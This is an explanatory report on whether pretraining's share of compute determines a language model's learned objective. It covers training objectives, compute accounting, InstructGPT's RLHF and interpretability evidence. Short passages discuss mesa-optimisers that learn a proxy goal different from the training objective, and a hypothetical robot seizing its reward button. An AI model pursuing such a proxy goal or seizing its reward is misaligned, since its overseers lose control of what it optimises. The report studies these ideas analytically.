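# Whether the share of training compute settles which stage's objective a language model has

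## The claim that compute decides a model's objective

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers turn such a network into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude through several stages of training. The network first gets better at predicting existing text, then at producing outputs that people or automatic checks score highly.

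People disagree about what to call the finished model. A common description is "next-token predictor", often with "just" in front of it. Some defend this description by arguing that the prediction stage used most of the computation, so prediction is what the model is really doing. This argument draws a conclusion about the network's inner workings from the amount of computation used in training, and that step is easy to miss.

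### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the network's parameters (also called weights, the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually follow in a very large body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then went off topic to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, named Bush and gave the dates of his two terms.

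Those two models differ in post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers keep the next-token loss but apply it to chosen examples of the output they want, such as a question with a good answer. According to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library, one difference from pretraining is that the loss counts only the response tokens, so the network takes the prompt as input but isn't trained to reproduce it.

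In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on text it generates itself. It receives a prompt and produces an output, called a rollout, which may be one sentence or a long series of actions with software tools. A scoring procedure rates the rollout, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

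In *State of GPT* (May 2023), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed four stages in training an assistant: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling (training the network that scores outputs) and reinforcement learning. In *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) still treat the split into pretraining and post-training as the classic arrangement. They object to it because safety, factuality and reasoning are addressed late, even though the patterns learned earlier strongly shape what the model can do.

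Continued pretraining and distillation also complicate the sequence. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training on new text, often code, before reinforcement learning begins. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, so the student can learn by imitation what the teacher learned by reinforcement learning.

### The two training objectives

A training objective is the function that the training procedure improves during a given stage. Write θ for the network's parameters and π<sub>θ</sub> for the probabilities it assigns. The pretraining objective, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states in its standard form, is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token:

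$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

D is the training corpus, x is a text from it, |x| is the length of that text in tokens, and x<sub><t</sub> is everything before token t. The actual next token contributes 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms) if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average.

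For reinforcement learning, *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes the aim as maximising the expected reward of a sequence that the model generates. With prompts x from a set P, rollouts y and a reward r, that is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, β D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>), from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the supervised fine-tuned model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

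In the pretraining formula, the parameters θ affect only the probabilities that the network assigns to a text, and the text is the same whatever the network does. In the reinforcement-learning formula, θ determines which texts get scored, because the model generates y. A rollout also has no "actual next token" for the model to get right or wrong. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) uses the reinforcement-learning term "off-policy" for standard next-token training, since its samples come from the corpus.

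The name of a training stage does not reliably give its objective. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), one of the algorithms in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, has the model answer questions, discards the answers that earned no reward, and trains on the rest with the same next-token loss as pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* applies reinforcement learning to ordinary unlabelled text, with a reward that depends on how well the model predicts the next segment. The share of compute spent on pretraining is therefore not quite the share spent on next-token prediction.

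### How to count compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. About 2 are used to run the network forward and produce its probabilities, and about 4 to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. Generating text needs only the forward part, so it takes about 2.

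A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters is pretrained on 5 trillion tokens of text. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining uses 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning on a billion tokens adds 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 0.02% of the total. The developer then runs reinforcement learning on 5 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, using 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and 6 to learn from it. This stage uses 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about 1.3% of the total. Reinforcement learning would need around 375 million such rollouts to match the compute used in pretraining.

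Numbers of that size are now plausible. Lambert describes a trend towards far more compute in every stage, with the balance shifting to RLVR. Some developers report hardware time instead of FLOP. For example, Lambert says the reinforcement-learning run of Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or about 150,000 GPU-hours. Hardware time and FLOP can give different shares for the same stage, which is a serious problem for models such as those of the software company Cursor, where post-training took most of the compute.

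### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

The phrase can describe a model's output. A typical network assigns a probability to each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats. This is true of a base model and remains true after any amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not help distinguish one stage's influence from another's. "Predictor" is also a slightly loose word, since a model writing a reply is choosing the text it supposedly predicts.

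It can also describe a model's training, meaning that developers trained the network on next-token loss for some part of its history. This can be true to different degrees, and compute share is one way to express the degree.

"Next-token predictor" can also describe the learned objective, which is what the finished network's own computation serves to achieve, if anything. In this sense, a next-token predictor would be a network whose internal processing works towards matching its probabilities to some body of text. Neither the output format nor the training record shows directly whether a network does this. *Predictive Minds* (2023) surveys ways of thinking about language models, and on some of them the trained model is distinct from the training process and need not share the nature of the training objective. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly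 objects that the "just a predictor" view confuses levels of optimisation.

This report calls these three readings the output sense, the training sense and the objective sense. Much of the disagreement over whether language models are "just" next-token predictors comes from switching between them. The claim that every language model is a next-token predictor is true in the output sense, but people who object to it have usually understood it in the objective sense.

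### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument from compute looks like this:

1. Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own training objective.
2. The training objective of pretraining is next-token prediction.
3. Pretraining used most of the model's total training compute.
4. The stage that used most of the compute determines the finished model's learned objective.
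5. Therefore the finished model's learned objective is next-token prediction.

The first three premises are about training history, and together they establish that the model is mostly a next-token predictor in the training sense, but the conclusion is about the objective sense. Only premise 4 connects the two senses, and people who make the argument in conversation tend to leave it out.

Premise 4 contains two claims, that a finished network inherits the objective of one of its training stages, and that this stage is the one with the largest share of compute. A critic can reject the first claim and hold that networks acquire habits and skills that happened to lower a loss or raise a score, without adopting either as an aim. A critic can also accept the first claim and reject the second, perhaps because a short final stage could redirect what the network learned in a long first stage.

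The premise supports calling a model "just a next-token predictor" only if Premise 3 holds, and Premise 3 is an empirical claim that is true of some models and false of others. By the same reasoning, a model trained with 60% of its compute on reinforcement learning would be a reward maximiser and one trained with 40% would be a predictor, even if the two behaved identically. An advocate could soften the premise by saying that the learned objective is a blend, weighted by compute share. This removes the abrupt change at 50%, but the advocate would still have to explain what a network three-fifths organised around reward would look like, and why the weighting should follow FLOP.

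A narrower inference from compute comes from a well-known source, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). It presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, and argued that this training could teach few new capabilities because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Even if that inference is sound, it concerns capabilities rather than the model's objective. A model could learn all its French in pretraining, and post-training could still determine whether it translates a French sentence or continues the paragraph.

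### The dispute in 2026

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce text by guessing which word is likely to follow another. Kelsey Piper criticised his article in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a column in the online magazine The Argument. She based her reply on how the models are trained and how they behave.

The argument from training is that text prediction is only the first step. Piper gave the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a question about who was president in 1880 and an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a document and produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the question among some old papers. Because current assistants attempt the poem, Piper concluded that they are not simply next-token predictors, and credited almost all of their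 intelligent behaviour to the work that follows pretraining.

As an example of behaviour, Piper described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to deal with a crash in a modified video game. The agent found the latest screenshot on the desktop, read the error message and fixed the fault while Piper did other work.

GPT-2 is a poor substitute for the base models that current assistants are built on, and Piper partly concedes this by calling it a very weak text predictor. Comparing GPT-2 with a current assistant changes the model's size and training data as well as its post-training. Lambert's pair shares one base model, so it isolates post-training better. The gap looks smaller there, because the base model did produce the right president before it drifted.

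Piper also proposes describing these systems instead as machines for finding the response their creators will most approve of. This is closer to what RLHF rewards. But using it to describe what the finished model does means inferring a learned objective from a training objective. This is much the same inference as in the compute argument, but from a later stage of training.

A reader commented on Piper's column that Harper was correct, arguing that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of production, that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, and that "almost all the information in the LLM is embedded in the base model". The first claim is true in the output sense, and nothing in the column refutes it. The quoted claim is about information, which is a different quantity from compute. Pretraining supplies a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement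 learning may supply one score for a rollout of thousands of tokens, so a stage can use much of the compute budget and convey little information. The reader would also need a bridging premise of the same form as premise 4, with "supplied most of the information" in place of "used most of the compute".

Neither Piper nor the reader relied on compute share. It came up more directly on the forum LessWrong, where a contributor asked whether the growing amount of reinforcement learning meant that frontier models should now be regarded as products of RL that started from a text predictor, rather than as "text predictors with some post-training". The same person also cited compute on the other side. A base model had taken far more of it than fine-tuning, which suggested that most of the effort goes into acquiring concepts and relatively little into shaping behaviour once the concepts exist. One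 reply counted scored events and calculated that reinforcement learning would need 99.9% of training to do as much shaping as pretraining. Another participant was reluctant to choose between the descriptions without knowing what question the choice was supposed to answer. This seems sensible, because the two descriptions agree on the order of training and differ mainly in which part counts as the model and which as the preparation.

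In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes repeats a guess that RLVR takes about 20% of training compute. He allows that the true figure could exceed half, but still credits imitation of existing text with most of what the models can do. His first piece of evidence is how much information each stage conveys per hour of computing. So the strongest case in this debate for pretraining's dominance does not depend on premise 3 and, like OpenAI's inference, is mainly about capabilities.

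### The rival criteria

Five other criteria compete with compute share. A behavioural criterion classifies a model by what it does in use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) takes this approach when it observes that users encounter models as joke tellers and sources of advice. A trace criterion looks for errors one would expect from a model trained to predict text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) does this, and warns that guesses about a model's goal can be wrong and need testing. A weight-change criterion measures how far each stage moved the network's parameters. An information criterion measures how much new information each stage's training signal gave the network. A most-recent-selection criterion assigns a model the function for which its latest training selected it. This is close to a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière, examined in *Large language models and linguistic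 intentionality* (2024), that further training could give a model a function tied to the state of the world as well as to the next word.

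## Base models, trained only to predict the next token

A base model is the easiest case for the argument from compute, because all of its training compute went into pretraining. This leaves only the question of whether a finished network inherits a training objective at all. If a network trained only on next-token prediction can still end up with a different objective, or with none, then a 90% or 60% share of compute can't settle which objective a model has either.

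### Levels of optimisation

In a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes people as the product of nested optimisation. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome builds a brain that learns from experience, and according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its synapses to reduce its errors. This produces a world-model, which includes knowledge such as the fact that tigers pounce. In a language model, the developer takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding. Someone doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction or her next sensation, though both shaped her brain. Alexander concludes that a language model is a next-token predictor only at the levels where a person is a predictor of sense-data.

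Selecting something for X does not guarantee that it pursues X. Evolution optimised the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use his to swear celibacy. This counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, but it is a poor guide to how often the same thing happens in language models. Evolution selects genomes, and much of what a person does comes from learning within a lifetime, whereas pretraining directly adjusts the parameters that compute each output. That probably leaves less room for a model to end up pursuing something other than what it was trained for. The monk's vow is also, as Alexander says, far from the conditions that shaped his brain, while a base model continuing a web page is doing exactly what it did in training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the same comparison with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*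 (2019), and warn in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

Alexander calls the simple version slightly off. He says evolution corresponds to a company pursuing profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of its senses. This second comparison is closer, but it depends on predictive coding being right about the brain. It is also a weaker argument against the predictor label than he suggests, because a defender of the label could accept the comparison and say that brains are predictors too.

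### How a Claude model anticipates line breaks

Alexander cites an Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, for evidence about what happens inside a network. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at a fixed maximum width, between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. To do this, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one and check whether the next word fits. It also has to learn how long each token is, because tokens aren't labelled with their length.

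The researchers averaged the model's internal activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Some attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) rotate this curve against a similar one for line width, so they respond strongly when the count is a little below the width. Several of these heads, each responding most strongly at a different distance from the width, together give a fine estimate of the space remaining. Late in the network, this estimate and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

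Interventions support this account. Deleting the character-count dimensions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers could change whether the model broke a 42-character line by overwriting the count at its end with the average for a different count. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew some of the counting heads to the wrong place and disrupted a line break that the model had predicted with probability 0.79.

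Alexander uses the study to argue against the idea that a model looks up which token tends to follow which. It is good evidence against that idea but weaker evidence against calling the model a predictor, because the whole mechanism ends in a probability for the next token and lowers the loss on a kind of text that is common in pretraining. An advocate of the label could reasonably say that this is how skilled prediction works internally.

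Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku as an assistant, so the network in the study had probably been through post-training. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the work on open models, including two families of base models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia-410m placed 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while the much larger GPT-2 XL placed 19.7% correctly, a gap that T-Tech attributes mainly to training data. A linear readout of the current position explained 72% of the variance in Pythia-410m and 36% in GPT-2. These readings are correlational, and the signal peaked in later layers than in Claude. Prediction training alone therefore seems able to produce the character count, but the evidence that it also produces the rotation mechanism is weaker.

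### The case for calling a base model a predictor

A base model's probabilities also work as forecasts, which is a better reason for the label than the output format. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether this holds for the meaning of a model's answers as well as for single tokens. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris") and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Perfect calibration then means:

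$$\mathbb{E}\left[y_{k^\star} - c_{k^\star} \mid c_{k^\star}\right] = 0$$

Here k<sup>⋆</sup> is the model's most common answer, c is its confidence in that answer, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this results from minimising the training loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would lower the loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement. The model can only make this correction if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore expected calibration to fail when a model reasons at length before answering, and it did,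 even in base models. It also failed in models that were instruction-tuned with reinforcement learning.

"Predictor" is an informative description of how a base model behaves. A user can read the spread of the model's short answers as a rough statement of uncertainty, though this is unsafe with many assistants. But a training process that removes easily corrected errors is enough to explain this behavior, whether or not the network contains a goal of being accurate.

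### Predicting text and making text predictable

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put the case for the label more strongly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. A person can easily write down a cryptographic hash followed by the plaintext it came from, because computing a hash is quick. A model that reads the hash first must crack it to predict the plaintext. The training task therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond that of the people who wrote the text.

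This is a sound argument about the task, but Yudkowsky's title and last line are about the models. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected that Yudkowsky defends the claim that GPTs are trained on prediction and then asserts that GPTs are predictors. None of the examples is relevant to the second claim, since a network could become very good at a prediction task without having prediction as its aim.

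A system that aimed at prediction might aim to give accurate probabilities for whatever text comes next, or it might aim to keep its prediction errors low. The second aim would give it a reason to make the text itself more predictable. If it could choose the next sentence, it might write "the the the" indefinitely, because it could then predict every word.

Pretraining does not reward a model for making its own output predictable. Suppose part of the corpus records fair coin tosses. Assigning 0.5 to each side gives the lowest average loss, 0.69 per toss. A model that assigned 0.99 to heads would produce very predictable output, because it would write almost nothing but heads. But its average loss on the corpus, where half the tosses are tails, would be 2.31, and training would push the probability back towards 0.5.

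The gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) show the same thing more generally. Leaving out the division by length, pretraining moves the parameters along the first expression below. The second is what training would use if developers rewarded a model for writing text that it finds probable:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

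Only the second lets the model influence the text that gets scored, and its update favours outputs to which the model already assigns above-average probability. Developers could train a model this way, but it would be reinforcement learning with predictability as the reward.

The loss on a later token does, however, affect what the network computes at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term pre-caching for computation that a network does at one position because it will help at a later one. They tested for it by cutting the part of the gradient that runs from later losses to earlier computation. On an artificial task that needed preparation, a normally trained network reached a loss of 0.0074, while the network with the cut gradient reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On real language, the cut made little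 difference to small models such as GPT-2 but a noticeable one to Pythia 2.8B. A base model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens, but the training text is already fixed, so training still doesn't reward it for steering the text toward tokens that are easier to predict.

If a base model had the goal of producing predictable text, the text it writes freely should be more predictable to it than human text is, probably increasingly so as the passage goes on and the model has more chances to steer it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured almost this quantity by comparing a model's entropy per token on its own output (its average uncertainty about what it will write next) with its loss on human text. Across four families of base models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, entropy rose as the output grew longer and ended well above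 the loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same rise in GPT-2 and an older kind of network.

This rise is the opposite of what a model seeking predictable text would produce, but it isn't a clean test of goals because Cao and colleagues attribute it to accumulating errors. In training, a model reads only real text, but when it generates, it reads its own slightly wrong text and drifts further off. That drift could hide a weak preference for predictable text. A sharper test would use a story that could equally well continue with a familiar nursery rhyme or a list of random digits. An accurate predictor would produce each about as often as similar documents contain it, while a model that preferred predictable text would produce the rhyme too often.

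### Why a training objective need not become a learned objective

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimises for, which they call its goal. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. Every trained network has a purpose, but whether it also has a goal depends on the algorithm it runs, and good performance alone doesn't establish that it has one.

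"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and calls its objective a mesa-objective, as distinct from the base objective used in training. The two can differ because training checks behaviour only on the training examples. In the paper's illustration, an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so the agent might learn either, and the difference appears only when it meets a blue door. A pretraining corpus is far more varied than a set of mazes and leaves fewer such coincidences. A base model is therefore more likely to keep predicting well on unfamiliar text, but this doesn't show that it does so by pursuing an objective.

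There is some evidence that prediction training can create an internal objective. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small networks to predict the next element of artificial numerical sequences. They found that the networks had learned to fit a simple model to each sequence as it arrived, in effect by reducing this error:

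$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \right\rVert^2$$

The s terms are the elements seen so far, and Φ is a temporary set of numbers that the network adjusts while it reads, with its trained parameters unchanged. This is the most favourable result for the view that base models inherit the prediction objective, since the inner objective is itself about prediction. But the two objectives differ, because training reduced the average error over all sequences, while the inner process fits only the sequence being read. The sequences were also nothing like language, so the result shows that inheritance of roughly this kind can happen but is little evidence of whether it does in a large base model.

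Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made the corresponding argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to act, and that computation was probably about rubbish. The robot has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button when it learns that one exists. Training that selects for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors.

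Turner limited the argument to a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, and said he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's claim and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner does say that a similar lesson applies to loss signals. When a base model is trained, the training program computes the loss from the network's output and uses it to change the parameters, but the network never receives the loss as input. The network could still come to represent something like its own prediction error, as von Oswald's small networks in effect did, but finding out whether it does requires examining its internals.

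All of a base model's training compute goes to next-token prediction, so it learned all its abilities, from counting characters to answering questions, because they lowered next-token loss on its corpus. We can also expect its probabilities to be close to the real frequencies on text like the corpus. Human ratings and automatic checks had no direct influence on it, unless the corpus includes text written by assistants that had been trained on them. But the 100% share doesn't settle what objective the model learned, and it supports calling the model a predictor no more than it supports the view that a base model has no objective at all.

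## InstructGPT, where reinforcement learning took under 2% of the compute

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in 2022. Pretraining took almost all of the compute, but post-training greatly changed the model's behaviour, so InstructGPT is a good test of the argument from compute. If the largest stage determines a model's objective, InstructGPT's objective is next-token prediction, and we would expect the model to still predict ordinary text about as well as GPT-3 did.

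### Where the compute went

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps after pretraining. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on around 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produced 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 prompts from customers.

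*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The pretraining figure comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, which multiplies 175 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

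| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 98.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The table leaves out the reward model, a separate network with 6 billion parameters. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training it took about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining, which keeps all of post-training just under 2%.

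The 1.6% includes compute that did not go into learning from human preferences. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary pretraining text, with eight examples for every rollout, which doubled the training time. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the 2 million examples came to 4 billion tokens and used about 50 of the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days. Generating rollouts and learning from their scores would then account for roughly 0.3% of InstructGPT's training compute.

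### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's output to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's. Pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had taken 27.5 petaflop/s-days, less than 1% of the compute used for the 175-billion-parameter version. Measured by the contractors' preferences, a short period of post-training made up for a more than hundredfold difference in pretraining compute.

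This measure favours InstructGPT, because the contractors judged outputs by much the same standard that the reward model had learned. The prompts also favoured it, since customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. But Ouyang and colleagues found similar results with prompts written for GPT-3 and with contractors who had produced none of the training data.

Some of the gap also arose because GPT-3 lacked the context to tell what the user wanted. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions when placed before the prompt. InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with the better prefix, and 85% against GPT-3 without one.

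The researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more instructions of the same kind, such as one for a story about a child with an imaginary friend. This is a sensible prediction, because a document that opens with a writing exercise may well be a list of exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story. At least 96% of its post-training data was in English, so it must have learned its French in pretraining. Given the same instruction in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote most of the story in English but called the frog a "groda". Post-training had taught it to carry out instructions in languages that were rare in the post-training data, though not always to answer in them.

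### The full objective

In the notation used earlier, the objective for InstructGPT's last stage is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other, so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

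The second term is the KL penalty, where the reference is the supervised fine-tuned model π<sub>SFT</sub> and β is 0.02. The logarithm, averaged over responses from the model being trained, is that model's KL divergence from π<sub>SFT</sub>.

The last term is the pretraining objective without the division by length, and with its sign reversed because training now maximises it. Its coefficient γ was 27.8. InstructGPT's training therefore still included next-token prediction during the stage that OpenAI called reinforcement learning, so that stage had two objectives.

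The researchers added this term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some tasks. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 39.9 at translating French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The score fell to 26.6 after reinforcement learning without the pretraining term, and to 36.8 with it. Adding the term made little difference to which outputs the contractors preferred. So a stage with under 2% of the compute could remove a third of a translation score that pretraining had produced, and the researchers needed more next-token training to recover most of the loss.

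### The optimum under reward and a KL penalty

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, with π<sub>ref</sub> as the reference model, it is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

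The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. At this optimum, the model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

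Suppose the reference model answers a question in one word 80% of the time and with an explanation 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the short answer 0 and the explained answer 1. With β = 1, the explained answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e, or 0.54, against 0.8 for the short answer. With β = 0.2, its weight becomes 0.2 × e<sup>5</sup>, or 29.7. The last column gives each model's average loss on a set of real answers, 80% of which are short.

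| Model | Short answer | Explained answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 3% | 97% | 2.92 |

At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, one point of reward multiplies the odds by e<sup>50</sup>, about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so the original 80:20 split hardly matters. The reference model still matters a lot, because its probabilities for whole responses differ by even larger factors. Suppose it gives a fluent 100-token reply a log-probability of −150. A string of 100 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would typically have a log-probability below −1,000, and would need about 17 more points of reward to become as likely as the fluent reply. So at this optimum the model would still write fluent text, and the reward would almost entirely determine which fluent text it wrote.

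### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained only to maximise reward should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a KL penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. A large β means weak evidence and a small change from the prior. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) expresses the same idea less formally, describing post-training as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution.

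This gives a reason, independent of compute share, to expect pretraining's influence to last. The optimum depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the amount of compute. If a developer used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and changed nothing else, the model would get closer to the same posterior, in which the prior would have the same weight. For InstructGPT, the prior is the fine-tuned model, so GPT-3 influences the result through that model.

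The argument applies to a model that has reached the optimum, and developers often stop training earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. When early stopping, rather than the penalty, keeps a model near its prior, the amount of reinforcement learning does matter.

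The penalty also covers less than the word "prior" suggests. Training computes it only on the model's responses to the training prompts, so changes in how the model handles other text don't increase it. Ouyang and colleagues showed that this is a real problem. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with no pretraining term and the original GPT-3 as the reference, they raised β a hundredfold, to 2. The reward dropped significantly, but the model did not recover its lost performance on two reading-comprehension tests. A large enough pretraining term did restore it.

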